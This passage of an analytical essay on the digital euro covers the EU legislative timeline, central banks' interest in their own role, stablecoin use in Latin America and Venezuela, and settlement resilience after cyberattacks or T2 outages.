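The law has not passed. The full Parliament voted 416 to 169 on 9 July to open negotiations with the member states, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026). Bonini's *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (2026) gave 13 July as the starting date. The two sides want an agreement by the end of the year, but a November round ended without one. They had not settled how to treat people under sanctions or what payments should cost, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026).

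The ECB's *Digital euro progress report* (2026), published on 2 December, was subtitled "From vision to readiness". The next day, Zazoom's *Euro digitale a rischio flop* ("Digital euro at risk of flopping", 2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing costs and limits.

The ECB's plan to be ready for a possible launch of the digital euro in 2029 assumes that lawmakers adopt the law by the end of 2026. According to Radiocor's *Bce*, Cipollone described in June a small pilot in 2027 and a wider one in 2028. Negotiators could still reach a political deal in December, but formal adoption by the end of the month looks difficult. The ECB says Lagarde's early departure as president will not delay the project (Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026)).

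### Central banks' interest in their own role

Most people who say that money needs central banks work for central banks. The ECB lists preserving the "pivotal role of central bank money" among its reasons for Pontes. Cipollone's warning about private dominance concerns control of the new markets as well as their safety. Central banks also earn income from their position, since banknotes pay no interest while the assets backing them usually do. A digital euro that paid no interest could bring in similar income.

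Fernando Navarrete, the Spanish Christian Democrat who drafted the Parliament's position, was long sceptical. At the start of 2026 he still argued for prioritising "private solutions" over a central bank currency, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs set to take position on digital euro regulatory framework*.

The Eurosystem replies that it wants to support private money rather than replace it. Lagarde, for example, thought tokenised bank deposits might be better than stablecoins for many large transactions.

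In *Sparking the transformation of finance*, Cipollone (2026) points out that the cost of connecting borrowers and savers in the United States has stayed at around 2% of the assets involved since the late nineteenth century, despite enormous improvements in technology. He thinks tokenisation could finally pass some of the gains on to them under the right conditions, and that central banks can help create those conditions. A neutral form of cash might well help by making it harder for one private issuer to charge everyone for access. But the history he cites is weak support for a central bank's role, because the Federal Reserve existed for most of the period in which costs didn't fall.

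The central bankers may still be right about settlement and emergency lending, where their argument can be checked against what private firms have achieved. The ECB also needs elected lawmakers to agree before it can decide on the digital euro.

### Where people distrust public money

Escrivá was speaking about trust to central bankers from Latin America, where many people have had good reason to distrust their own currency. In an International Monetary Fund paper that Lagarde cited, Marco Reuter estimates that Latin America's stablecoin flows equal about 7.7% of its GDP. His figure for Africa and the Middle East is 6.7%.

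These figures measure transactions, not savings. In a country with a GDP of $100 billion, $770 million of tokens that changed hands ten times a year would produce flows equal to 7.7% of GDP. Lagarde also says that the overwhelming majority of stablecoin transactions still take place within crypto markets. Reuter's estimates suggest heavy use in Latin America but can't show how many people have abandoned their national currency.

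A more direct sign of distrust came in January 2026, when some buyers in Venezuela paid as much as $1.40 per Tether token to get out of the bolívar, the country's currency. Traders would normally have closed such a gap by buying tokens for a dollar elsewhere and selling them in Venezuela. They evidently could not do so fast enough, perhaps because it was hard to turn bolívares back into dollars.

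Venezuela has a central bank, whose governor was at Roda de Bará, but these buyers still preferred a token from a private company based in El Salvador. Their preference counts against the idea that central banks provide trust simply because they are central banks. Escrivá made a more modest claim about the region, saying that trust there had taken two decades to build.

But Tether promises dollars, so its Venezuelan buyers were relying on the Federal Reserve's record on inflation instead of their own central bank's. This supports Escrivá's claim that a stablecoin cannot be the anchor, since the anchor here was the dollar. It doesn't support the idea that such a token needs a central bank as guarantor, because people bought Tether even though the Federal Reserve has never promised to stand behind it.

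The case is less relevant to Europe. People in the euro area have a currency with fairly low inflation and can move it freely, so they have less reason to pay extra for dollar tokens.

### Lending after a cyberattack

After a cyberattack, a central bank can have unlimited money but no good way to use it. This follows from how emergency lending works. Escrivá mentioned AI and the guarantor role in the same speech, but he did not make this argument.

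Lending does help other banks affected by an attack on one institution. It helped the smaller banks that borrowed from the Federal Reserve during the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied.

Central bank lending does much less for a bank whose records are corrupted. Suppose an intruder alters the accounts of a bank with a million customers and €10 billion in deposits. The central bank could lend it the full €10 billion, but the bank still would not know how much it owed each customer. A deposit insurance scheme would have the same problem. The central bank would also find it harder to judge whether the bank was solvent, since it would have to rely on the damaged records.

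If the attack stops T2, the central bank can hardly lend at all, because it lends by crediting accounts there. The rules on final settlement protect an honest recipient when the sender goes bankrupt, but they could also make it harder to recover money if an attacker has forged payment instructions.

To be a guarantor in this situation, an institution needs clean copies of the records, stored where an intruder cannot reach them, and the authority to decide which version counts. The Eurosystem has that authority over its own accounts, but it is not clear that it has it over customers' accounts at commercial banks.

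Banknotes can change hands without a computer. EconoTimes reports that 92% of the 8,205 shops, restaurants, hotels and leisure businesses in an ECB survey accepted cash in 2026, up from 90% in 2024. But a cash machine checks the customer's account before it pays out, so during an attack, banknotes would mostly help people who already have cash. Offline digital euros would be similarly useful, at least until people needed to top up their devices.

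### The danger of a single system

In May, Escrivá called for core settlement to stay with central banks. But when more trades settle in one public system, more of them stop if it fails. Pontes adds to this dependence for now because its payments become final only in T2.

The design greatly affects reliability, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a tokenised trade needs T2, Pontes and a private platform, each is available 99.8% of the time, as T2 was in 2025, and they fail independently. All three would then work at once 99.4% of the time (0.998³). Over T2's roughly 5,700 opening hours a year, at least one would be down for about 34 hours, compared with 11 for T2 alone. If either of two separate systems could settle the trade instead, both would be down together for less than a minute and a half a year.

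The Eurosystem has finished most of the repairs it planned after the February 2025 outage. Once payments can become final on the new Pontes ledger and banks can keep money there overnight, some trades might be able to settle while T2 is down. But the ECB does not present Pontes as a backup, and the ledger will come under the same legal framework as the other TARGET Services.

Lagarde defends a common public system on the grounds that competing private tokens would split the market. Private systems may also fail together, because they may share software or a cloud provider. Thousands of computers hold copies of a public blockchain's records, so losing one does little harm. But most of those computers run similar software, and someone who steals a stablecoin issuer's digital keys may be able to create new tokens that the computers all accept as genuine.

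A safer arrangement would add a second way to settle in central bank money, using different software and sharing as little equipment as possible with T2. The emergency channel that the operators opened in February 2025 was a small step in that direction, but to keep the euro area's payments moving, it would have to handle hundreds of thousands a day instead of a few dozen.
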